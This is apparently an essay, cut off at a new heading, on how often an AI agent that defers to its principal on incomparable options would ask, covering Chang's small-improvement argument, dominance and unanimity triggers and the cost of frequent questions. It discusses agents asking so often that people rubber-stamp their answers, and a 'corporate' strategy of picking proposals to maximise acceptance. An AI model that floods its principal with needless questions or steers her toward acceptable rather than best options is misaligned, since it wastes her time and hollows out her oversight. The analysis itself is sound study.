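# How often an AI that defers on incomparable options would ask, and what the asking costs people

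## The deferral rule and the worry that it would ask too often

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, called the principal, by doing things such as booking trips, moving money or rewriting files. The principal has left no instruction for most of the choices this involves. A deferral rule makes the agent stop at certain choices and ask the principal to decide. Some philosophers and AI researchers want such a rule for choices between incomparable options, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Whether people could tolerate the rule depends a good deal on how often the agent would ask. The rule's proponents have argued much less about this than about whether an AI should ask.

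### What "incomparable" means

In the standard example, from the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), you have tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. The sorbet is tart and cold, the pie is sweet and warm, and neither tastes better. That might mean they are equally good. Adding enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely better tests this, because if the two desserts had been equally good, the improved pie would now have to taste better than the sorbet. But you may well prefer the pie with cream to the pie without it and still find that neither dessert tastes better than the other.

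Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. In three lines:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, but it is not better than the sorbet.
3. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

The step to the third line needs the principle that when two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the sorbet could replace the plain pie in line 2, and the pie with cream would have to be better than the sorbet, which the same line denies. Chang deliberately picks a matter of taste because you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to say that you simply lack information.

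The argument predates its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a full version, about preferences, in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later gave the version that philosophers usually cite, in which someone chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career still does not make it better than the musical one. Some critics reject the conclusion because they think one option is better but we cannot tell which, and others because they think "better" is vague.

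Philosophers define "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "incommensurable" for the relation in the dessert example and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation of value at all. Raz treats the two words as synonyms. Chang uses "incommensurable" to mean only that no common unit measures the two things. Things that are incommensurable in this sense can still have an obvious ranking, such as a lifetime achievement and an apple pie, where the achievement adds more to your well-being. From here on, "incomparable" covers every case in which neither option is better and they are not equal, whatever the explanation.

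A person's preferences can also have gaps, which are pairs of options where the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete. Standard decision theory rules them out with an axiom called Completeness, which says that for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference and a gap can look alike to an observer, because in both cases the person favors neither option. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them. A diner who is indifferent between pie and cake will take the pie once someone adds cream to it, while a diner with a gap may still favor neither.

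### Who has proposed the rule

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, lists three things an agent could do once it recognises that its options are incomparable. It could defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, most likely by randomising, or resolve the choice itself by revising its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang thinks that no known technology lets an agent do the third much as people do, and that building an agent that could might be dangerous. The practical alternative to deferring is therefore a random pick, which requires no attention from the principal. Wang is content with random picks for small matters, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but much less so for grave choices.

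Chang is the best-known advocate of deferring. In her chapter *Human in the Loop!* (2024, in the collection *AI Morality*), she asks designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person when they face one. As Wang quotes her, a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". She reasons that because people face hard choices, machines meant to share our values and choose for us should face them too.

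Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that are on a par. Two options are on a par when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and the two are similar in overall value.

So her rule applies only when options are on a par. She distinguishes parity from uncertainty, from vagueness, and from incomparability in her own narrower sense, where no comparison is possible at all. In those three cases she would let a machine flip a coin, but she thinks the way the options compare never makes that permissible in a hard choice. On a strict reading of her rule, a machine would ask less often than under a rule that covers the whole incomparable family. How much less often depends on whether the machine can tell parity from the other three cases. The dessert test alone cannot do that, because it only rules out one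 option being better than, worse than or equal to the other.

In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang also says that when the reasons run out, a person can commit to one of the options, and that the commitment creates a new reason. Someone who commits to philosophy over law then has more reason to be a philosopher. She holds that machines cannot do this for us. An AI that always forced a ranking would be like well-meaning parents who pick your career and your spouse. Even if none of their choices were bad, your life would be less your own.

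AI researchers have arrived at a similar idea for a different reason. In *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014) considered a software agent that trades in an electronic market for a user. They used incomparability to represent cases where the user would like to keep several options open and put off the final decision. Their reason for putting it off was lack of information, and Chang would not count a choice as hard on that ground.

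The most developed model comes from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). It treats a robot assistant and a human as players in a game. Only the human knows her utility function, which scores how good each option is for her. The robot estimates it from a record of her preferences and then acts at once, does nothing, or defers, in which case she chooses between its proposal and the status quo. If she has two utility functions that sometimes conflict, some pairs of options become incomparable to her, but the usual way of collecting preference data still makes her choose one. She weighs the two considerations a little differently each time, so she sometimes reverses her choice and looks erratic to the robot even though she is rational. If the robot also works from a single best guess about her wishes,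 with no measure of its own uncertainty, it never defers in this model. If she can report that two options are incomparable, deferring is again never a dominated move for the robot, as long as she is rational.

Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant of this kind to defer "more frequently" because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, which leaves the robot more uncertain, and not because incomparable options are common. When the robot's own possible moves are incomparable, the model leaves it undecided and it takes no action. A rule for deferring on incomparable options would have to be added at that point.

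### The worry

The worry is that, if incomparable options are common, the agent will ask people so many questions that they approve whatever it suggests, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

Chang's own remarks give the first part some support. She says that we face hard choices "all the time", calls them ubiquitous in *Hard Choices*, and gives examples ranging from whether to have children to what to have for dessert. The rule could apply across that whole range because its trigger depends only on how the options compare. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) draws on her work to argue that whether to hand a decision to an AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values in play, not on the stakes. A prompt tied to risk, such as one that appears before an agent deletes a folder or spends a thousand dollars, would not appear for trivial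 choices, whereas a rule tied only to structure would apply to sorbet and pie as readily as to law and music.

Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which could face a great many hard choices because safety, comfort and progress trade off against one another at every moment. Handing them all back to the driver would defeat the purpose of having the car drive and would create serious safety hazards. Wang suspects that the same holds for algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, and so focuses on agents that choose neither very often nor very fast. That restriction is sensible, but it helps less than it seems to, because even an agent that manages someone's email and calendar, where there are no emergencies, may make hundreds of small choices a day.

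The second part of the worry is that people who are asked too often may stop thinking about their answers. Engineers and doctors who work with alarms use the term "alarm fatigue" for people's tendency to respond less to alerts when there are many and few of them matter. The equivalent for an AI's questions is rubber-stamping, or accepting the agent's suggestion without weighing the options. When a principal rubber-stamps, the agent has in effect made the choice itself, but it has also used up her time and left a record that a human decided. Flipping a coin would have saved her time and allowed a more accurate record of how the choice was made.

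How much damage careless answers do depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to learn how the principal makes trade-offs, the agent will learn the wrong weights. On Chang's account the loss is more serious, because the person is asked in order to commit to an option, and someone clicking through a queue of prompts isn't committing to anything. Chang allows in the *Cherwell* interview that people can drift into the option of least resistance, and says only that this "would be a shame". An agent that asked fifty times a day might make drifting the normal way to answer.

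None of this establishes that the agent would ask too often, because "all the time" doesn't specify how often hard choices arise. A person can face hard choices every day while almost everything her agent decides is easy, because one option is plainly better or because two are interchangeable. The agent could also face many more hard choices than she does, since it makes more choices in an hour than she would ever notice. The number of questions and the quality of the answers also need separate evidence. People might answer twenty short questions carefully, or approve the only one they get all week without much thought because it came with a recommendation.

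### Counting the questions

For the number, a simple identity organises the work:

**questions per day = choices per day × share that reach the rule × firing rate**

The first term counts every point at which the agent had more than one option. The second is the fraction of those points at which it applies the test. Many are never tested because an instruction, a default or a permission setting has already decided the choice. The firing rate is the fraction of tested choices that trigger the rule.

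Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices a day for a principal who will tolerate five questions a day. If every choice reaches the rule, the rule can fire on at most 0.5% of them, and a firing rate of 5% would produce 50 questions. If only 2% of choices reach the rule, the agent tests 20 a day, and the rule can fire on up to 25% of those. Whether the rule asks too often therefore depends on how many choices reach it as well as on its firing rate.

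The terms also have to describe the same choices. Psychologists studying hard choices select hard ones, so the share that people cannot rank in those studies is weak evidence of how often an agent would face such choices in its next thousand actions. Multiplying a firing rate from career dilemmas by a count of file edits would give a large but meaningless number.

The firing rate has to come first. Nobody can measure it until the trigger is fixed, so the first step is to choose a test for incomparability. The next step is to work out what the small-improvement argument implies about frequency, and then to look at experiments on how often people fail to rank two options. The other two terms, choices per day and the share that reach the rule, are needed later to convert the firing rate into questions and hours.

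Questions per day is still not the burden. Each question takes time to answer, and it also carries an interruption cost, meaning the time and errors it causes beyond the answering. Benavoli and colleagues show how a price on messages changes the robot's decision in the simpler version of their model, where the human has a single utility function. Asking is then optimal only if

expected value of asking − value of the better alternative ≥ cost of the message

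where the alternatives are acting at once and doing nothing. If acting is worth 10 by the robot's estimate, doing nothing 9, and letting the human decide 11.5 on average, a question is worth asking as long as it costs no more than 1.5. They conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. That is an odd place to stop. The cost of a question is a fact about her time, and leaving it out of the robot's sums does not give her the time back. Nor does the inequality carry over to incomparable options as it stands. With two utilities that do not reduce to one, the gain from asking is no longer a single number to set against the cost.

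The last ingredient is the quality of the answers, which depends on how people respond under load and is hard to judge without a way to tell a considered decision from a reflexive click. Fatigue can lower that quality, and so can the way the robot chooses its proposals. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy in which the robot picks proposals to maximise the chance that the human will accept them. They call it "corporate" because it produces many messages over repeated rounds, and companies that charge by use earn more when people interact more. Under this strategy, even a robot that knows a rational person's wishes exactly may propose any option she prefers to the status quo, however far it falls short of the best one. She would accept sincerely, but her acceptance wouldn't show that she would have picked that option from the full list.

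## Choosing the test for incomparability

Two tests that both seem to mean "neither option is better" can lead an agent to ask at very different rates on the same choices. Suppose an agent that books flights scores each one on price, length and comfort. Under a dominance test, it asks unless one flight is at least as good as the rest on every dimension, whereas under a unanimity test, it asks only if acceptable ways of weighing price, length and comfort rank different flights first.

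### Dominance

A dominance trigger is easy to build because the agent compares scores one dimension at a time and never has to decide how much money an hour of someone's time is worth. Its firing rate is also easy to work out in a simple case. If the scores of two options, A and B, are independent and continuous, exact ties practically never occur, and A has a 50% chance of being ahead on each dimension.

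1. A is ahead on all d dimensions with probability (1/2)^d.
2. B is ahead on all of them with the same probability.
3. So one of the two dominates with probability 2 × (1/2)^d, which equals 2^(1−d).

**share of pairs left unranked = 1 − 2^(1−d)**

That is 50% for two dimensions, 75% for three and 94% for five.

The agent asks more often when the list of options is longer. With n options, a given option ranks first on one dimension with probability 1/n, and on all d dimensions with probability (1/n)^d. At most one option can rank first on every dimension, so these probabilities add, and the chance that some option dominates is n × (1/n)^d, or n^(1−d). The agent asks in the remaining 1 − n^(1−d) of cases, which is 96% for five options and three dimensions.

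Wang objects that a dominance test treats some easy choices as incomparable. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option dominates, because the cake is better in one respect, but nobody finds that choice hard. Since one small advantage for the worse option is enough to make the agent ask, an agent that learns to notice more considerations will ask more questions even though its choices have become no harder.

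Dominance also does not distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Wang's example is a shopper offered either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. She may be indifferent between the bundles, in which case a coin toss would be fine, or she may be unable to rank them. In both cases neither bundle dominates, so the agent asks.

A system can also use dominance under another name. Maarten Buyl and colleagues study when language models may use discretion. They identify those cases by conflicts between principles, and Wang points out that in their setting this amounts to dominance. An agent with ten written principles and an instruction to ask whenever two of them conflict would be using dominance with ten dimensions.

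Dominance works well for discarding bad options. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing out donated livers in the United States. They compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the severity of the cases that received transplants. They could discard any policy that did worse than another on every measure. They left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

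### Unanimity among permissible weightings

The unanimity trigger comes from a model of value. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, represent a comparison by the set of preference orderings that a person could permissibly have. There are usually several, because no fixed exchange rate holds between the considerations that matter, and a range of rates is acceptable. A permissible weighting is one acceptable set of rates. In their model:

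- A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- A and B are incomparable ("incommensurable" in their vocabulary) if the permissible orderings disagree.

They compare the orderings to the members of a jury, and suggest that a person who is torn has something like a small jury in her head. Philosophers who think that "better" is merely vague can use the same model by treating each ordering as one way of making the word precise. So the arithmetic doesn't depend on who is right about vagueness. For the same reason, this trigger cannot pick out cases of parity, the only cases where Chang wants the rule to apply.

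Wang turns the jury into a design for an agent that would contain several reward models, each a formula that adds up an option's scores using slightly different weights. Engineers already combine models, usually by taking a vote to get one well-informed answer. Wang proposes a unanimity rule instead, to find where the models' results differ. If all the models score one option higher, the agent prefers it, and if they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their results conflict, the choice is hard. Wang has not tested whether this concept is feasible and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

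Decision analysts have used much the same test for practical reasons. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods in which the analyst starts with many candidate models of a client's preferences, drops those that conflict with what the client has said, and treats one option as preferred only if every remaining model agrees. In the paper's example, a client prefers an option that scores (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one that scores (0, 4, 0). If a criterion on which two options score equally never affects their comparison, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). Her answer does not determine how (1, 1, 1) compares with (0, 2, 2).

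A case with two dimensions shows how the trigger works. Option A scores 10 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, and option B scores 4 and 9. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first dimension is permissible, and the second dimension gets the rest.

| Weight on the first dimension | A = (10, 2) | B = (4, 9) | A improved to (10.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

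B wins at 0.4 and A wins at 0.6, so the agent asks. Improving A to (10.5, 2) changes neither result, so as with the pie and the sorbet, a small improvement does not make A the clear winner. A's first score would have to rise above 14.5 for A to win at every permissible weight.

The agent needs to check only the weights at the two ends of the permissible range, because A's lead over B changes linearly with the weight. The two options tie at a weight of about 0.54. If the range were 0.4 to 0.5, B would win at every weight and the agent would not need to ask. A dominance trigger would fire on this pair whatever the range.

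### How the range of weights sets the firing rate

For two dimensions, the firing rate under unanimity comes from a simple picture. Draw the difference between A and B as an arrow in the plane. For any given weighting, a line through the origin, at right angles to the weights, separates the arrows that favor A from those that favor B. As the weight on the first dimension moves from 0.4 to 0.6, this line turns by 22.6 degrees, which is the angle between the directions (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). An arrow in the area that the line sweeps across favors A under some permissible weightings and B under others. If all directions are equally likely, then

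**share of pairs left unranked = angle spanned by the weights ÷ 180°**

For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the share is 12.6%. For weights from 0.45 to 0.55, the angle is 11.4 degrees and the share is 6.3%, so halving the range roughly halves the number of questions.

If every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible, the line turns by 90 degrees and the share is 50%, the same as for dominance. The dominance test therefore amounts to requiring agreement among all possible weightings, including absurd ones that give a dimension no weight. This is why it classes the options in the cake example as incomparable.

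All directions are equally likely when the scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The shape of the distribution matters little. If scores are instead spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the 12.6% becomes 13.0%. Correlation between the dimensions matters much more, as the following figures for normally distributed scores show. A correlation of +0.5 means that an option that is good on one dimension tends to be good on the other.

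| Permissible weights on the first dimension | Correlation +0.5 | No correlation | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (dominance) | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 14.4% | 24.2% | 38.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7.3% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.9% |

The column that applies depends on where the options come from. Files that an agent might open to answer a question may be more or less useful overall, with their merits positively correlated. Flights, apartments and suppliers are more likely to belong on the right of the table, because a seller whose product is worse in every way has to cut the price or leave the market. An agent can also cause the problem itself by discarding all dominated options before it applies a dominance trigger, since it will then ask every time more than one option survives.

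Adding dimensions also raises the share of unranked pairs under unanimity, but far less than under dominance. With two dimensions, a weight range of 0.4 to 0.6 means that neither may count for more than one and a half times as much as the other. Applying the same limit to every pair among three dimensions leaves 17.9% of pairs unranked, against 75% under dominance. (With three dimensions, the permissible weightings form a patch on a sphere, and the share of unranked pairs is the patch's perimeter in degrees divided by 360.) An agent that tests 20 choices a day would therefore ask three or four questions under unanimity and 15 under dominance.

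Longer lists have a mixed effect, but on average they raise the rate at which a test fires. With five options and two dimensions, the dominance test fires 80% of the time, up from 50% with two options. For unanimity with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the rate can be bounded by plotting the five options as points and drawing an outline around them. As the weight moves across its range, a line of equal total score turns through 22.6 degrees, and the winner changes each time the line lies flat against an edge of the outline. The outline of five normally distributed points has 4.1 edges on average, so the expected number of changes is 4.1 × 22.6 ÷ 360, or about 0.26. The test fires only if the winner changes at least once, so its rate can be no higher than 26%.

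An extra option can also remove a question. Add C = (7.5, 7) to the earlier example. C scores 7.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 7.3 at 0.6, higher than both A and B at each end, so the agent can pick it without asking. A dominance trigger would still fire, because A is better than C on the first dimension and B is better than C on the second. An agent may therefore ask its principal fewer questions if it searches a little longer for a good compromise.

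None of these figures depends on how large the differences between options are, so filtering choices by stakes has to be a separate step.

The result depends heavily on how wide the range of weightings is, and the philosophy offers little guidance on this. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that the weights can vary "within certain limits", and Wang asks for reward models that differ slightly, but neither gives a number. A designer would have to choose the range, and one who wanted fewer questions could always narrow it, even if that excluded acceptable weightings.

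### Treating near-agreement as agreement

Hájek and Rabinowicz expect incomparability to be common. They think that many comparisons we would call clear leave some room for a different preference, often so little that we overlook it. If so, an AI that asks unless every weighting favors the same option will sometimes ask when the principal thinks the answer is obvious, because a single weighting at the edge of the range favors a different option.

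Their model suggests a remedy because it allows degrees of incomparability, measured by the proportion of permissible orderings that agree. Einstein and Bach are plausibly incomparable in genius, but it gets easier to favor Einstein if we replace Bach with Chopin and then Schumann, and Einstein clearly surpasses Salieri. When nearly all the orderings favor one option, they call it "almost better". Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider these degrees a step forward but dispute how they are used in population ethics.

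An agent could act without asking whenever one option is almost better, meaning that it ranks higher under most of the permissible weights. Suppose these weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. If the agent acts when one option ranks higher under at least 90% of them, the share of pairs that trigger a question falls from 12.6% to 10.1%. If two-thirds is enough, the share falls to 4.2%. These results depend on how one counts the orderings that the weights produce. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow an ordering to count for more if it is more reasonable, and would choose how much each one counts to fit the value judgments we already accept.

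An agent that acts on "almost better" asks fewer questions, but "almost better" rankings can form a cycle. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three orderings, which run from best to worst as 3-2-1-4, 2-1-4-3 and 1-4-3-2. Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. An agent that needed only two-thirds agreement could swap 1 for 2, then 2 for 3, then 3 for 4, without asking. It would end up with an option that all three orderings rank below the one it started with.

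Raising the threshold makes the circle longer but doesn't prevent it. Circles can be built with any number of options, and with eleven, 90% of the orderings support each step. The circle cannot arise with two dimensions and a single weight, because any two-thirds majority then includes the middle weighting, and one weighting cannot rank options in a circle. With more dimensions, an agent with this kind of trigger should compare its latest option with the one it started from, as well as with the one before.

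### A deferral model with incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues use dominance as the test in their December 2025 deferral model. When the human has several utility functions, each move in the game has a list of payoffs, and the robot can rank two moves only if one list dominates the other. Their result that deferring is never dominated does not hold for a human who makes random errors. With such a human, deferring is always dominated if the robot is certain of her utilities, and may or may not be dominated if it is uncertain.

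"Never dominated" is a weak recommendation. The model assumes that when the robot defers, the human keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposal is better. So if the robot knows that the two options are incomparable, asking her has the same result as doing nothing. Asking can improve on doing nothing only if there is some chance she would find the proposal better. In this model, asking is useful because of what the robot doesn't know, but the deferral rule is meant to apply even when the robot knows everything relevant and the choice is still hard.

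Benavoli and colleagues expect more deferral because of the same kind of uncertainty. If the robot is 90% confident that its proposal is better on each of two utilities, and the estimates are independent, it is only 81% confident that the proposal is better on both. With five utilities, its confidence that the proposal is better on all of them falls to 59%. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the game with a single utility, but give no deferral rate for several utilities.

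Either trigger may also fire when the agent is unsure what its principal wants, which Cailloux and Destercke call "absence of knowledge", as opposed to "knowledge of absence". Wang rejects a trigger that is easier to compute, based on how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over its options, partly because it has the same problem. An even split can also mean that the options are equally good.

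An example in Benavoli and colleagues shows both the weakness of dominance and the best reason for using it. The human compares an act with utilities of 9.1 and 8.88 to one with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05. The second act is 0.37 higher on the first utility but 5.83 lower on the second, so neither act dominates, and the human keeps both. If the two scales were comparable, the first act would win whenever the first utility had less than 94% of the weight, and few people would call the choice hard.

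But the robot cannot assume that the scales are comparable. Her choices reveal only how each utility orders the acts, so the robot has no basis for comparing a gap of 0.37 on one scale with a gap of 5.83 on the other. Dominance needs only the two orders, whereas unanimity needs scores on a common scale, because "weights from 0.4 to 0.6" means nothing until someone fixes the units. In the example of A and B, doubling all the scores on the second dimension turns the options into (10, 4) and (4, 18). B then wins at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the robot no longer asks, although the options themselves have not changed.

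## What the small-improvement argument implies about frequency

Neither trigger has a firing rate until we know which options the agent will meet. The small-improvement argument is the usual reason for believing in incomparable options, and it is tempting to go straight from there to the view that they are everywhere. That runs together three claims:

1. Some pairs of options are incomparable.
2. A pair can stay incomparable while one of the options improves a good deal.
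3. Most of the choices that people or their agents face are between incomparable options.

If the argument works, it proves that some pairs of options are incomparable, which takes only one example. The improved option doesn't have to be available. In Raz's version, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), it is enough that there "could be" one. Repeating the argument with larger improvements can show how much one option must improve before a particular pair becomes comparable. But repeating it can't show what most choices are like, because that also depends on which options people face.

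Philosophers often state the claim about most choices without arguing for it. Chang, in her chapter of the same collection, calls hard cases between different kinds of option "rife in human life". Andersson and Herlitz say in their introduction that examples "abound", and offer Mozart against Michelangelo and deafness against muteness. But on the same page they list comparisons that many people make without hesitation, such as treating a gunshot wound before a sprained ankle. Neither list gives a proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes only a conditional claim, about what would follow if incommensurability were "sufficiently pervasive". Chang's claim also doesn't imply that incomparability is common. She thinks parity is common, and Marshall, in *the existentialist of hard choices*, an interview with her, introduces her as holding that incomparability in her narrow sense is rare.

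### How long a pair stays unranked

An early version of the small-improvement argument used an improvement that wasn't small. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, quotes Ronald de Sousa's 1974 example of a woman who ranks neither $1,000 nor her virtue above the other, and still ranks neither higher when the sum is raised to $1,500. But each increase has to be judged separately, because someone unmoved by an extra $500 might still be moved by an extra $50,000.

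In the earlier example of A = (10, 2) and B = (4, 9), A wins at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 only if its first score is above 14.5. B wins at every weight in that range if A's first score is below about 8.7. The agent cannot rank the two options when the score falls between those limits, a gap of 5.8 points.

Suppose the agent keeps meeting new versions of A, which differ only in their first score, and compares each one with B. If those scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, 6% of them fall in the band. The share is 29% if they are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and 83% if they are spread evenly from 8 to 15. The band is the same in all three cases, so we can infer very little from its width about how often the agent would ask.

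For some pairs the band may have no upper end. Raz discusses people who are indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks they are refusing to rank companionship against money, not valuing companionship more, and that this refusal is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* (Andreou 2021) examines versions of the argument that use very large improvements. In the abstract of a talk for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Andreou says there seems to be a way around these too. On this view, if any options are strictly incomparable, at least one of them mixes good and bad so that we cannot class it as good, bad or fairly neutral overall. Two plainly good restaurants would therefore never be strictly incomparable, although a diner might still be unable to rank them.

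### Which options people actually face

The best argument that most choices are hard is that people discard the bad options before they deliberate. The remaining options tend to be close in overall value but may still be very different in kind, and that difference widens the range of cases in which the options can't be ranked. Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, finds it plausible that such a range exists when the considerations in favor of each option are very different.

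The earlier model with two uncorrelated scores gives a rough idea of how strong this selection effect is. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, it left 12.6% of random pairs unranked. If someone instead draws 20 options and orders them by the sum of each option's two scores, the top two are unranked 33% of the time. With 100 options, the figure is 40%.

The reason is that a pair is unranked when

**difference in (first score + second score) < one fifth of the difference in (first score − second score)**

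ignoring signs. The left side measures how far apart the options are overall and the right side how much they differ in kind. Keeping the options with the highest sums shrinks the left side and leaves the right side alone.

The selection effect is large, but in this example the best option still beats the runner-up at every permissible weight more than half the time. Whether the top two are unranked most of the time depends on the range of weights. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the top two of 20 options are unranked 52% of the time, compared with 24% for a random pair.

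A restaurant menu is an everyday example of selection, because someone has already removed the dishes nobody wants. *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox, and is ethics a waste of time* (2018), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, points out that choosing from a great menu can be hard even though little depends on it, which supports Chang's view that hard choices need not be momentous. But a great menu is designed to be full of appealing options, and most of an agent's choices don't come from anything like a menu.

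Many routine choices have an obvious winner. An agent looking for last month's invoice will usually find one file with the right name and date. In other cases, one option's only advantage is negligible. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) gives the example of two careers, one with much better working conditions and the other with a salary a few cents higher. We can ignore the few cents, so there is nothing to trade off, but a dominance trigger would still fire, as it does in the cake example.

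Other options are so similar that they are practically equal. For example, A′ = (4.6, 8.3) and B = (4, 9) differ in the same way as A and B but by a tenth as much. They are unranked at weights from 0.4 to 0.6, so a unanimity trigger fires. But adding half a point to A′'s first score makes it win at every weight, whereas adding half a point to A's left A and B unranked. If half a point is too small for the principal to care about, the small-improvement argument gives no reason not to treat A′ and B as equal. An agent that ignored differences of that size would avoid many pointless questions.

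The frequency of hard choices also depends on what counts as one choice. Someone who narrows 20 flights down to two makes 18 rejections, which may all be easy, and then one choice that may be hard. If each step counts separately and the rejections are all easy, at most one choice in 19 is hard. If the whole booking counts as one choice, it has a 33% chance of ending in a hard comparison in the model above. Chang's claim is more plausible for whole decisions that a person would recognise as such than for the steps in an agent's log, but the argument doesn't determine which to count.

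### If hard cases are vague cases

The usual objection to the argument is that "better" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is indeterminate. Gustafsson (2013) agrees that the argument fails because some comparisons might be indeterminate, but he rejects Espinoza's reliance on the mere possibility of indeterminacy.

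Broome goes further and argues that these cases involve only vagueness. He uses Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. If the journey became steadily safer, staying would definitely be better at first, and leaving would definitely be better by the end. Somewhere in the middle it may be indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome denies that there is any stretch where definitely neither is better and the two are definitely not equal.

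Broome's original argument relied on what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Suppose there were a range of safety levels for the journey at which definitely neither leaving nor staying was better. Just past that range, where the journey is a little safer, staying would still be definitely not better, and it would be indeterminate whether leaving was better. But the principle implies that leaving would then be definitely better, so there could be no borderline cases at the edge of the range. Since "better" obviously has borderline cases, Broome concluded that no such range exists.

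Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, replied that the principle is dubious, and Broome now accepts that it has exceptions. He was persuaded by an example from Luke Elson, who prefers to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination, but it is unsettled whether France is. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large. Broome calls the example "highly contrived" and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson 2017) defends the vagueness view without the principle.

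Chang replies that we can settle a vague case by stipulation, but not a hard one. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if a teacher cannot rank two very different finger paintings and arbitrarily declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's, it is still an open question how they compare. Her opponents attribute the remaining doubt to anxiety about high stakes, so she chose an example in which little is at stake.

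None of this changes how many cases lie in the middle of the range. If the agent asks whenever no option is definitely better and the options are not definitely equal, it will ask the student the same questions whether Broome or Chang is right. Vagueness could still help a designer. Broome argues that it comes in degrees, so leaving gets closer to being better as the journey gets safer. That gives the agent a reason to act without asking near the edges of the range, much as it would with options that are "almost better".

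### If there is always an answer that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have exact boundaries, which we can never discover. On this view, losing one particular hair makes a man bald, but no one could find out which one. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, apply it to hard comparisons, such as whether a painter, Francis, is more creative than a musician, Kate. If hard cases are vague cases and epistemicism is true, then Francis is either more creative than Kate, less creative, or exactly as creative. A slightly better fresco may change the answer, but we cannot tell when it does. Flanigan and Halstead don't defend either assumption.

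Chang meant her dessert example to rule out ignorance as the explanation, but in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* she says that her grounds for doubting that explanation are "by no means conclusive". An epistemicist could reply that tasting a dessert doesn't reveal the exact boundary of "tastes better".

If epistemicism is true, the agent would ask just as often, because it cannot use a ranking that nobody can know. But the question would seem odder, because the principal cannot know the answer either. The agent would be asking her to guess, or to take responsibility for a choice that neither of them can get right except by luck.

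Ordinary ignorance, by contrast, does affect how often the AI would ask. Flanigan and Halstead think that many published examples depend on facts that someone could find out. They illustrate this with two carrots, one of them locked in a safe. We cannot say which is longer, but one of them may well be. An agent that can open the safe should do so before asking. How many questions this saves depends on how many of the agent's hard cases involve missing facts that it can find out.

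Flanigan and Halstead also point out that it is often difficult to tell where the hard cases begin. We may be unable to tell whether Francis is better than Kate or merely not worse. A designer who sets exact limits on the weights hides this problem. An agent that also asks whenever it is unsure whether a case is hard will ask more often.

### If the argument runs the other way

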